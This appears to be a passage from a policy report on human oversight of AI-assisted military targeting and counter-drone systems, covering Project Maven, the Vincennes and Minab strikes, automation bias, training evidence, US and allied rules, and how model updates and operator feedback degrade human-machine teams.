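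The tapes also contradicted the first public account. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or near the time of firing. The system did not record that altitude until about half a minute after the missiles hit, as the wreckage fell. Some may have remembered a number they saw after the missiles hit, although this would not explain reports, made before the launch, that the aircraft was descending.

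The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to their displays, but no disciplinary action. Crowe wanted the Navy to look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. The former naval officer in Ding's study had asked for much the same thing during development in the 1970s.

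### Where people approve targets in Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military targeting. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, was built by the software company Palantir and combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that the system takes in more than 179 data feeds. Vision models detect objects in images, and large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents.

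A person can intervene at two main points. First, a targeter accepts or rejects a possible target that the software has flagged. An accepted detection moves into a workflow, where the software can help rank targets and suggest munitions. Later, a commander decides whether to strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Even if his statement is entirely true, it doesn't establish how thorough the targeter's check was or how much the commander knows about it.

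Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, gives the most detailed public account of that check. According to GZERO Media's report of her account, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also described an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

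The figure of 5,000 is a capacity for processing targets, not a count of targets struck. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Central Command had reported hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran and about 12,000 by early April. She cautioned that AI was not necessarily the reason. Central Command confirmed that it was using AI tools and said they had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. It did not name Maven, which Manson identified from her own reporting.

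The targeter's clicks are consistent with automation bias but don't prove it, because the anecdote doesn't show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. His lack of insight into why the machine suggested them is more worrying, because it would have left him little basis for spotting the wrong ones.

### What 5,000 reviews a day would take

If each target deserves ten minutes of a person's attention, reviewing 5,000 targets would take about 833 person-hours, the equivalent of 104 people working on nothing else for eight hours. The ten minutes is an assumption for illustration.

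| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Person-hours for 5,000 targets | Eight-hour shifts for 5,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167 | 833 | 104 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 167 | 21 |
| 30 seconds | 8 | 42 | 5 |

A staff of 21 could give 1,000 targets ten minutes each. With 5,000 targets, the same staff could give each one two minutes. A second independent reviewer for each target would double the staff hours, and breaks or consultations would add more.

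The number of missed errors also grows with volume. If 5% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, they miss 15 errors in 1,000 targets. At 5,000 targets they miss 75, even if they still catch the same share. To keep the number at 15, they would have to catch 94%. If haste reduced their catch rate to 40%, they would miss 150.

Real reviews are less uniform. A tank in open desert may take only seconds to review, while an apartment block may take days. Staff may never propose a strike on many of the targets the system processes, and later checks could catch some mistakes. Language models could also shorten a review by finding and summarizing the relevant documents, but a reviewer who reads only the summary depends on the same software for both the target and the evidence about it. Unless the military adds reviewers or makes checking much faster, a fivefold rise in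 targets leaves less time to review each one.

### The school in Minab

In February 2026 an American strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) put the death toll at more than 150, while Iranian state media said at least 168 children had died. Critics quickly suspected AI, partly because of earlier reports that the US military had used Claude. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to ask Hegseth how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether it would investigate the attack on the school as a war crime.

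Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts and outdated information. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on an American target list for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources, including business listings, mentioned the school. Albergotti's sources said analysts either missed this information or did not add it to the targeting database.

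This account is plausible but less certain than its headline suggests. Much of it is inferred from how the military normally handles such targets. The claim that AI would probably have avoided the error is also untested. A vision model that compared old and new images might have detected the walls, but software that treated the compound's database entry as correct would have repeated the mistake.

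Under the normal procedure, people review the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a computer-vision check that compares satellite images for changes. This is a weakness, because the tool best able to find a subtle change is used only after a person suspects one. A reviewer who sees an established military target and no warning has little reason to request the check. That could lead to an omission error even if no AI model produced a false output. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested such a check for Minab.

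In May 2026 the Pentagon was still investigating, and Lyngaas reported that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any part. People and software may both have contributed. An outdated entry could have come from people, reached the planners through software, and passed a hurried human review. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, said investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output involved. To answer that, they would need to know what each reviewer saw and how long each had to examine it.

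### Maven in Somalia and Syria

In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia. It reports that civilian harm increased after the US introduced AI to its targeting, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced that harm. A version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), adds that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that the technology made targeting more accurate.

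Shabibi, drawing on Manson's reporting, dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, at an air base where American special forces were stationed. The developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The number of American strikes that involved Maven's algorithms remains secret. Outside analysts can therefore compare the periods before and after its introduction, but not strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not.

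A before-and-after comparison alone cannot show that a new system caused a rise in civilian deaths. Deaths could also rise because commanders ordered more strikes, had looser rules, or attacked more populated places. Suppose 10 strikes killed 10 civilians in the year before the system arrived and 40 strikes killed 20 in the year after. Deaths doubled, but deaths per strike halved. If the system had informed only 10 of those 40 strikes, neither change would be strong evidence of its effect. Changes in how well people recorded casualties could distort the comparison further.

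Somalia may also have been an unusual place to test Maven. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the campaign there was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. If oversight was weaker, that could have affected civilian harm with or without AI. The analysis is a reasonable basis for asking anyone who claims that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer to produce evidence, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the additional harm.

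Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

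If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person mistakenly judged the people in it to be a threat. A test of the detector's accuracy would have counted the case as a success. But the detection still mattered, because the commander might never have considered the vehicle without it. Better detection can expose more civilians to human misjudgement if the people who assess the detections have no better way to tell who is inside.

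### What only decision records could settle

The same uncertainty surrounds Lavender, the Israeli risk-scoring database described earlier, because Wood and colleagues' account of it rests mainly on interviews. Interviews can reveal practices that an army would rather not discuss and show how particular analysts remember working. However, they cannot establish how long a typical review took, because the people who agree to talk may not be typical and, as the Vincennes crew showed, people can misremember even a dramatic event within days. An army's description of its procedures may explain what analysts were supposed to do but not what they did.

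Time stamps would show how long each review lasted, but duration alone is a poor measure of quality. A short review might be a formality after an hour's work by another analyst, or it might be the only check anyone made. A useful record would show what the software displayed, which evidence the reviewer opened, whether the reviewer changed anything, and who approved the result. Tapes that preserved both the data and the operators' actions allowed the Vincennes investigators to establish that the altitude readout was correct.

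Even with a complete log, investigators could learn which decisions were right only by comparing a sample of them with independent evidence of who or what was at each location. The sample would have to include targets that reviewers rejected and targets that nobody struck. If investigators looked only at strikes that drew complaints, they would find a high error rate among those cases and learn little about the rest. With a proper sample, they could estimate how often reviewers accepted Maven's wrong targets and how often they rejected its right ones, neither of which is reported in the public accounts of Maven.

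## What can training, procedures and rules do at deployment?

The commander of the air base that bought the counter-drone software must still decide who may act on a "hostile" label, what that person must check first, how long the check may take, when the crew must switch the software off, and who answers for the result. These decisions affect how many of the software's errors lead to wrong jamming decisions, even if the model and the screen stay the same.

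### What a unit has to settle

The time available limits what training, procedures and rules can do. Suppose the radar detects a small drone 1,200 metres from the fence, flying towards it at 20 metres a second, and jamming works only if it starts before the drone comes within 200 metres. The crew has 50 seconds, of which the software takes five to produce a label. An operator needs 15 seconds to consult the flight schedule and ten to look through the camera, so there is ample time to make both checks on one drone. If two drones arrive together, the checks take 50 seconds and the operator has only 45. The operator could not then obey an order to make both checks on every drone. The commander could add a second operator, buy a longer-range radar, or require only the schedule check when several drones arrive at once.

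The order also has to cover what the software does if time runs out before the operator finishes checking. Software that jams a drone unless someone stops it can bring down a friendly one, while software that waits for approval can let an attacker through. The better default depends on which error would do more harm, and that can change during the day. Automatic jamming is easier to justify when no friendly flights are due.

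Requiring a second person's approval takes time and may add little. A sergeant who sees only the operator's verdict can't tell whether the operator checked carefully. The order could require the sergeant to look at the camera image before hearing the verdict.

A crew needs a rule for switching the software off that it can apply during a watch. Suppose testing found that 2% of the software's labels were wrong, and the commander orders the crew to stop using it if four or more of the last 50 are wrong. If the error rate is still 2%, about 2% of batches of 50 would have that many errors by chance. If it has risen to 10%, about 75% of batches would. The rule works only if somebody finds out which labels were wrong, and the crew shouldn't wait for four errors if it is snowing and the developers had no images of snow.

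Responsibility should rest with whoever controlled the conditions. An operator can be held responsible for skipping a check that the order required, but a commander who allowed four seconds for a check that takes 25 should be held responsible for the result. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026).

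ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026, the department will count a counter-drone system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. That depends on having the right people, policies, permissions and training, as well as on delivering the equipment.

### When the procedure causes over-reliance

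An operator with no bias towards the machine may still follow most of its errors if the procedure leaves no better option. Quotas are the simplest case. Suppose a targeting reviewer takes four minutes to check a recommendation properly, which catches 80% of the wrong ones, and 30 seconds to accept one without checking. The reviewer can check 120 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. If headquarters demands 240, the reviewer has time to check only about 103 and must accept the other 137 unchecked.

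| Quota per shift | Fully checked | Wrong recommendations (5%) | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 6 | 1.2 (20%) |
| 240 | 103 | 12 | 7.9 (66%) |

The reviewer's attitude and skill are the same in both rows, but anyone who looked only at the decisions would conclude that the reviewer had become far more trusting under the higher quota.

Default approval has a similar effect. If a "hostile" label takes effect unless the operator objects within 20 seconds, and a check takes 25 seconds, the jammer will act on wrong labels while the operator is still checking them.

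Procedures can also make it harder to refuse than to accept. Hegseth's counter-drone memo tells officials to weigh the risk of delay and to attach a signed explanation to any rejected request. It applies to the offices that approve equipment for fielding and leaves the rules for using it unchanged. Requiring a signed explanation is reasonable there, because an office that delays a request seldom suffers the consequences. A similar rule for operators at the console would be dangerous. If rejecting a label required a two-minute form and accepting it took one click, a busy operator would have a strong reason to accept. The unit could avoid this by asking for a brief reason for a random sample of both acceptances and rejections.

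Finally, a superior may order the crew to trust the system. An operator who obeys may follow the system when it is wrong, but whoever gave the order made the mistake in judgement. Testers could separate the effect of orders from that of operators' own bias by running similar crews in a simulator under different orders. If crews told to check the labels followed far fewer wrong ones than crews told to trust them, more training in human bias would be the wrong remedy.

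### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

In a 2024 CSET report, Kahn and colleagues compared how the US Army and US Navy organised air defence around automation. Both services had systems that could track and engage aircraft and missiles with little human input. They judged that the Army's organisation favoured the machine, while the Navy's favoured the human operator.

The Defense Science Board found in 2005 that the Army ran Patriot largely automatically and trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. This suited a battery expecting a ballistic missile, which leaves hardly any time to deliberate. On an Aegis ship, the captain decides how much to automate. The crew enters rules, known as doctrine statements, about which tracks the system may engage and how. The captain can reserve automatic fire for extreme situations.

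The comparison suggests that automation does not inevitably lead to over-reliance. Two services can use comparable technology and give people very different jobs. Hawley, too, traced Patriot operators' trust in the machine to their training.

The comparison between Patriot and Aegis does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. Patriot's friendly-fire deaths in 2003 are consistent with that claim, but the Vincennes crew killed 290 people under the Navy's more human-centred arrangement. The services also differed in more than training and procedure. Patriot crews were guarding against missiles with about a minute to decide, while Aegis crews watched mixed sea and air traffic, with different equipment and a senior officer in the room. Both systems have fired at real targets too rarely for anyone to calculate comparable error rates. These cases also drew attention because of accidents, so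 they provide little evidence about the many watches on which either arrangement worked.

Kahn and colleagues recommend training, design and process as remedies for automation bias. These are sensible, but comparing two services that differed in all three cannot show which matters most. A stronger test would put similar crews in the same simulator and randomly assign half to begin in automatic mode and half to approve each engagement. Both groups would face the same mixture of missiles, friendly aircraft and wrong symbols.

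### What training has been shown to do

Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Comfort is a risky aim for a training course. A better measure of the course's success is how many machine errors trainees follow or miss afterwards.

**Warnings** help with wrong advice but seem to do little about missing advice. In the study by Kupfer and colleagues, participants checked more after a warning about system errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants in a simulated flight task about automation bias and the errors it causes. Two-person crews did no better than individuals, and the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a warned operator has reason to doubt the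 labels on the screen but no clue where to look for a drone without one. A unit would need a separate procedure to find unlabelled drones, such as a camera sweep every ten minutes.

**Exposure to machine errors** makes people check more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people manage a simulated process-control plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some complacency remained. The sample was small, and the participants were not soldiers. People who see mainly a system's weaknesses tend to underestimate it, so crews should see the system's correct labels as well as its wrong ones, and learn which conditions produce the wrong ones.

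**Practice without the aid** preserves the skills an operator needs to question the machine's output. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-eye skills had mostly survived years of automated flying. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation had been doing for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising an instrument failure. A drone-defence crew might likewise remember how to aim the jammer but struggle to work out which tracks are friendly. The simulator study did not test whether manual practice reduces automation bias. Practice *with* a reliable aid is no substitute, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it does not overcome complacency.

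**Accountability** has the most mixed record. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But imposing accountability on professional pilots made no difference in a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, though pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked more. Kupfer and colleagues also found no significant effect from telling people they were responsible.

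One possible explanation is what people think they will have to justify. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to explain how they reached a decision than when they expect to be judged only on the outcome. It also helps if they know this before they decide and don't know which answer their audience wants. At the air base, a sergeant could pick a few labels from each watch, correct or not, and ask the operator which evidence he opened. The review covers judgement in general, so applying it to military software is an extrapolation.

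There is little evidence on how long these effects last. The experiments on warnings, planted failures and accountability measured behaviour during the study or shortly afterwards, so they don't show how a crew will behave six months later. The best evidence of durability comes from training against other biases. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues gave people a single session with a computer game or a video about biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. The game reduced measured bias by more than 30% immediately and by more than 20% at least two months later. It gave players practice and personal feedback, which a lecture does not. But the participants answered test questions about human reasoning and had no machine to rely on, so a similar effect on automation bias is plausible but untested. Until someone measures it, a unit should assume that the effect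 of training fades and plan refresher courses.

The Pentagon has few people to organise such courses. Its "responsible AI" office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, GAO found. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that the shortfall could make it harder to teach service members about AI, including when not to delegate a decision to it. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a curriculum within 120 days to teach personnel about AI's capabilities and limitations and how to use it under the applicable guidance. General knowledge of AI may not be enough, though, since it did not predict which of the cadets and civilians asked to identify aircraft would follow wrong advice.

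### What the rules require of operators

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive also calls for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions.

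The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. Under Provision G, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision therefore covers commanders who approve strikes as well as analysts who use the systems.

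British and NATO texts use similar language. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. The wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". At the United Nations, a group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

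| Text | Key wording about people | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Department policy |
| Political Declaration, provision G (2023) | "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" | Political commitment, not legally binding |
| UN expert group (2025 draft) | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Draft |
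| UK JSP 936 (version 1.1, 2024) | "appropriate human oversight" | Ministry policy |
| NATO principles (revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Alliance principles |

Almost every phrase depends on the word "appropriate" or a similar term. This flexibility has a purpose, since a ship's crew under missile attack cannot spend hours checking each target, as operators may need to do for an apartment block. But the phrases don't specify how long a check should take, which evidence the operator must see, or how many machine errors a trained crew may miss. The air-base commander could quote any of them to justify either a 45-second check or a four-second one, so local orders have to set the numbers.

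The American wording may also change soon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the directive's latest revision. On 5 June 2026 the White House memorandum ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. At a Senate hearing in May, Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He expected policy to set different risk levels for different kinds of autonomy.

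A revision will also have to address the directive's scope, which is limited to *weapon systems*. Software that proposes a target to a person, who then orders an aircraft to strike it, can influence the decision without being part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring systems such as Maven more clearly within rules written for weapons. It would also subject many planning tools to more scrutiny, and the department would have to decide how to distinguish targeting software from ordinary intelligence software.

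### The "AI-first" strategy

In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon announced that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Hegseth called for adoption at "wartime speed". These words do not remove the requirement for human judgement, and a unit could in principle adopt software quickly and still train its crew well. But training, staffing and checks take time, which programmes have to find while their leaders press them to move faster.

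GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets set out in a 2021 department memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the memo is not a binding instruction and that some of the projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is across the department. The auditors also found that, as of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, and that the council that shares advice among the department's components had not met between late 2024 and August 2025.

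The White House memorandum likewise orders faster adoption and requires testing, training and AI systems that people can monitor and correct. It makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy "at every level of command". That provision does not establish who is accountable when an operator accepts a wrong target within a time limit set by a superior.

### Does human approval secure human judgement?

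Hegseth told senators that people make the decisions, which is the Pentagon's position. Their approval matters because a person who approves a strike can bring in knowledge the software lacks and can be punished for acting unlawfully. The Israeli experiments on strike decisions found no evidence of automation bias, which gives the position some support.

Operators also need to be able to act. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, argued in September 2026 that trust in a system is crucial when an airman has only seconds to respond to massed drones. Epirus sells such systems, but the time pressure he describes is real. He also expects people to move from inside the loop to outside it as trust grows, and there would then be no assurance that a person approves each engagement.

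Critics put the opposite case to Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the commission announced that the hearing would examine the human-rights and humanitarian implications of military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly argues that automation bias and short decision times turn human supervision of autonomous weapons into rubber-stamping.

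The Pentagon and its critics are partly answering different questions. The Pentagon is addressing who has the authority to decide, and its critics are addressing whether that person's decision depends on the evidence. Suppose a reviewer rejects 5% of the software's right recommendations and 5% of its wrong ones. A human has approved every strike and can answer for it, but the review has made the remaining recommendations no more accurate. If the reviewer still rejects 5% of the right ones but 60% of the wrong ones, the review does make the rest more accurate, which the Pentagon's argument depends on. A unit could find out which kind of reviewer it has by planting known errors in an exercise.

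Critics differ on the remedy. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that present oversight cannot keep up with targeting at machine speed, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgements must stay with humans. It also proposes using AI to improve oversight. This could give reviewers more evidence in the same amount of time, though they might come to rely too much on the second system as well.

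Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. A legal minimum would stop a programme from designing a system that leaves out the human decision, but five seconds is too short for most checks. At that rate, one person could approve 5,000 targets in just under seven hours. The air-base operator would need 15 seconds to consult the flight schedule for a single drone. The proposal would also let operational commanders waive the minimum and would exempt time-critical defensive systems, the kind of weapon the Patriot crew in Kuwait was operating.

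## What changes after fielding, as models and people change?

The commander's orders suit the current software and crew, but during sustainment the environment, the model, the staff and the staff's skills soon change. After a year with the counter-drone software, an operator has a sense of when its labels are right. He might know that it recognises small quadcopters but mislabels fixed-wing drones at dusk. Any of these changes can make this knowledge wrong while the screen looks the same.

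A distribution shift, such as the arrival of winter or the enemy buying a different drone, can make the software less accurate. Other changes mislead operators even if the software's error rates stay the same. During a ceasefire hostile drones become rare, so a larger share of the "hostile" labels are false, as with the launcher detector. An operator who learned in heavy fighting that these labels are nearly always right would trust them too much.

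When an operator leaves, the successor inherits the written orders but not the operator's sense of the software, such as the habit of doubting its labels at dusk. Operators who stay may lose their skill at identifying drones unaided, and then they can't check a label even when they suspect it is wrong.

Updates change the model itself, and operators may have little time to learn each version. Suppose a new version arrives every three months, and an operator handles 20 tracks on each of 50 watches between updates. If the model mislabels 2% of them, the operator encounters about 20 errors in 1,000 tracks, spread over different drones, weather and times of day. Even if someone tells him which labels were wrong, he may only be starting to see a pattern when the next update arrives.

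### When a better model makes a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) began the research on this problem. The term "backward compatible" comes from software engineering, where it describes an update that older programs still work with. In the paper's example, a doctor learns over a year to trust a 95% accurate model on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate model that makes mistakes on those patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it.

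Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

Suppose the counter-drone software improves from 950 correct labels in 1,000 to 980, and the old version had been right about all 20 drones that the new one mislabels. The new version keeps 930 of the old version's 950 correct labels, which gives a score of 0.98. That score is high, but if all 20 errors involve one type of friendly drone that appears 40 times, the software now mislabels half the drones of a type that operators had learned to accept at a glance.

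Bansal and colleagues tested how people cope with updates by hiring online workers to play a game with an AI that labelled objects as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The AI started at 80% accuracy, so accepting every label earned nothing on average, and players could profit only by learning where it failed, such as on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

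When the update introduced new errors, teams did worse than with the old, less accurate version, because players had to relearn where the AI failed. Updates that introduced no new errors improved the results. Under the payoffs used, a player who knew the old version's weakness perfectly would earn 320 cents per 100 objects. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors fall on objects where that player trusts the AI. A player who kept the same habits would then accept the AI's answer correctly 65 times and wrongly 15 times, and earn 20 cents.

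Players recovered as they learned the new pattern. Operators at an air base would probably take longer, because the players saw the result of every decision immediately and the AI's errors followed a simple rule.

The researchers also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger dataset always improved performance, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. These figures may exaggerate the problem for fielded systems, since few armies would use a model trained on 200 examples. Some of the new errors may also come from a different cut-off between the two labels, because the performance measure is based on how well the models rank cases.

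Developers can reduce new errors by adding a penalty during retraining. Training normally minimises a loss *L*, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Bansal and colleagues minimised

*L* + *λ* × *D*

where *D* is the same loss counted only on examples the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much those examples matter. They found that developers could gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but that high compatibility could require a real sacrifice.

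Later work has concentrated on the models. Srivastava and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) that new errors can appear even when the data stay the same, because training involves chance. They also found that large datasets with noisy labels often made updates more accurate but less compatible. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan and colleagues reduced new errors in image classifiers by giving extra weight to images the old model had classified correctly. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues reduced them by up to 40% in a language model update. How much such methods would help military operators is untested.

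Before an update, a unit could run the old and new versions on its own recordings and list the kinds of drone on which the new one does worse. A specific warning, such as one about survey drones at dusk, is more useful to a crew than an overall accuracy of 98% because the crew can act on it. The unit would need a new list for each version. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems warns that rapid configuration changes make it hard to generalise from any particular test.

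### Do people lose skills when they work with an aid?

Much of the recent field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera while software marks possible polyps on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after.

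The software may not have caused all of this large drop. The patients in the two periods differed, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Its search found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the period when they used AI software.

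| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. A moderate loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval extends to odds 24% lower, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

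A Japanese hospital installed adenoma-detection software in half its examination rooms and tracked detection from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that performance did not decline in the rooms without the software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the research on skill loss inconsistent. The two prospective studies make a rapid, general loss of skill less likely, but they do not rule out a smaller one. In aviation, the 2014 Boeing 747 simulator test of pilots' skills did not follow the pilots over time.

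Military analysts share one risk with the doctors, because an on-screen box draws their attention to one place. Zhou cites research in which viewers' eyes moved less far across the image when the software was on. An analyst who got used to searching this way might miss more when the software failed.

The size of the effect in doctors can't be assumed to apply to drone-defence operators. The doctors still steered the camera by hand, and some alternated between working with and without the software. Drone-defence operators might go months without identifying anything unaided, so they could lose more skill. Recruits who have only ever used the software have no earlier unaided skill to lose, and a before-and-after study of experienced staff would not detect that problem. Twice a year, each unit could test its own people by having them identify recorded drones without the software, using recordings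 in which it has confirmed the drone's identity by other means.

### When operators' decisions become training data

Engineers need labelled examples to retrain a model, and operators' decisions are a cheap source. Suppose the software reports 1,000 hostile drones and 10% of the reports are false. Operators accept all 900 true detections and 70 of the 100 false ones. If the engineers treat every accepted detection as correct, they add 970 labels, of which 70 are wrong:

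(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 1.00) = 0.07 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 7.2%

The operators' review therefore reduced the share of wrong labels only from 10% to 7.2%. An office that used rejections to estimate the software's error rate would also get 3% instead of 10%, because the operators rejected only 30 of 1,000 detections.

| False detections that operators accept | Wrong labels in the new training data | Error rate implied by rejections | True error rate |
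|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 4.3% | 6% | 10% |
| 70% | 7.2% | 3% | 10% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 1% | 10% |

As operators become less careful, the training data get worse, but the software appears to improve. A programme manager who saw only the rejections might conclude that the crews needed less time for checking.

The harm from wrong labels depends on where they fall. Randomly scattered errors may do little harm to a model trained on thousands of examples. But operators are more likely to accept plausible mistakes, so the errors probably cluster, like those that annotators share during development. If all 70 wrong labels are on one type of survey drone, and the engineers have only 30 correctly labelled examples of it, 70% of the training examples of that type are labelled hostile. Drones that both the software and the operator missed get no label, and the next version may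 learn to treat them as background.

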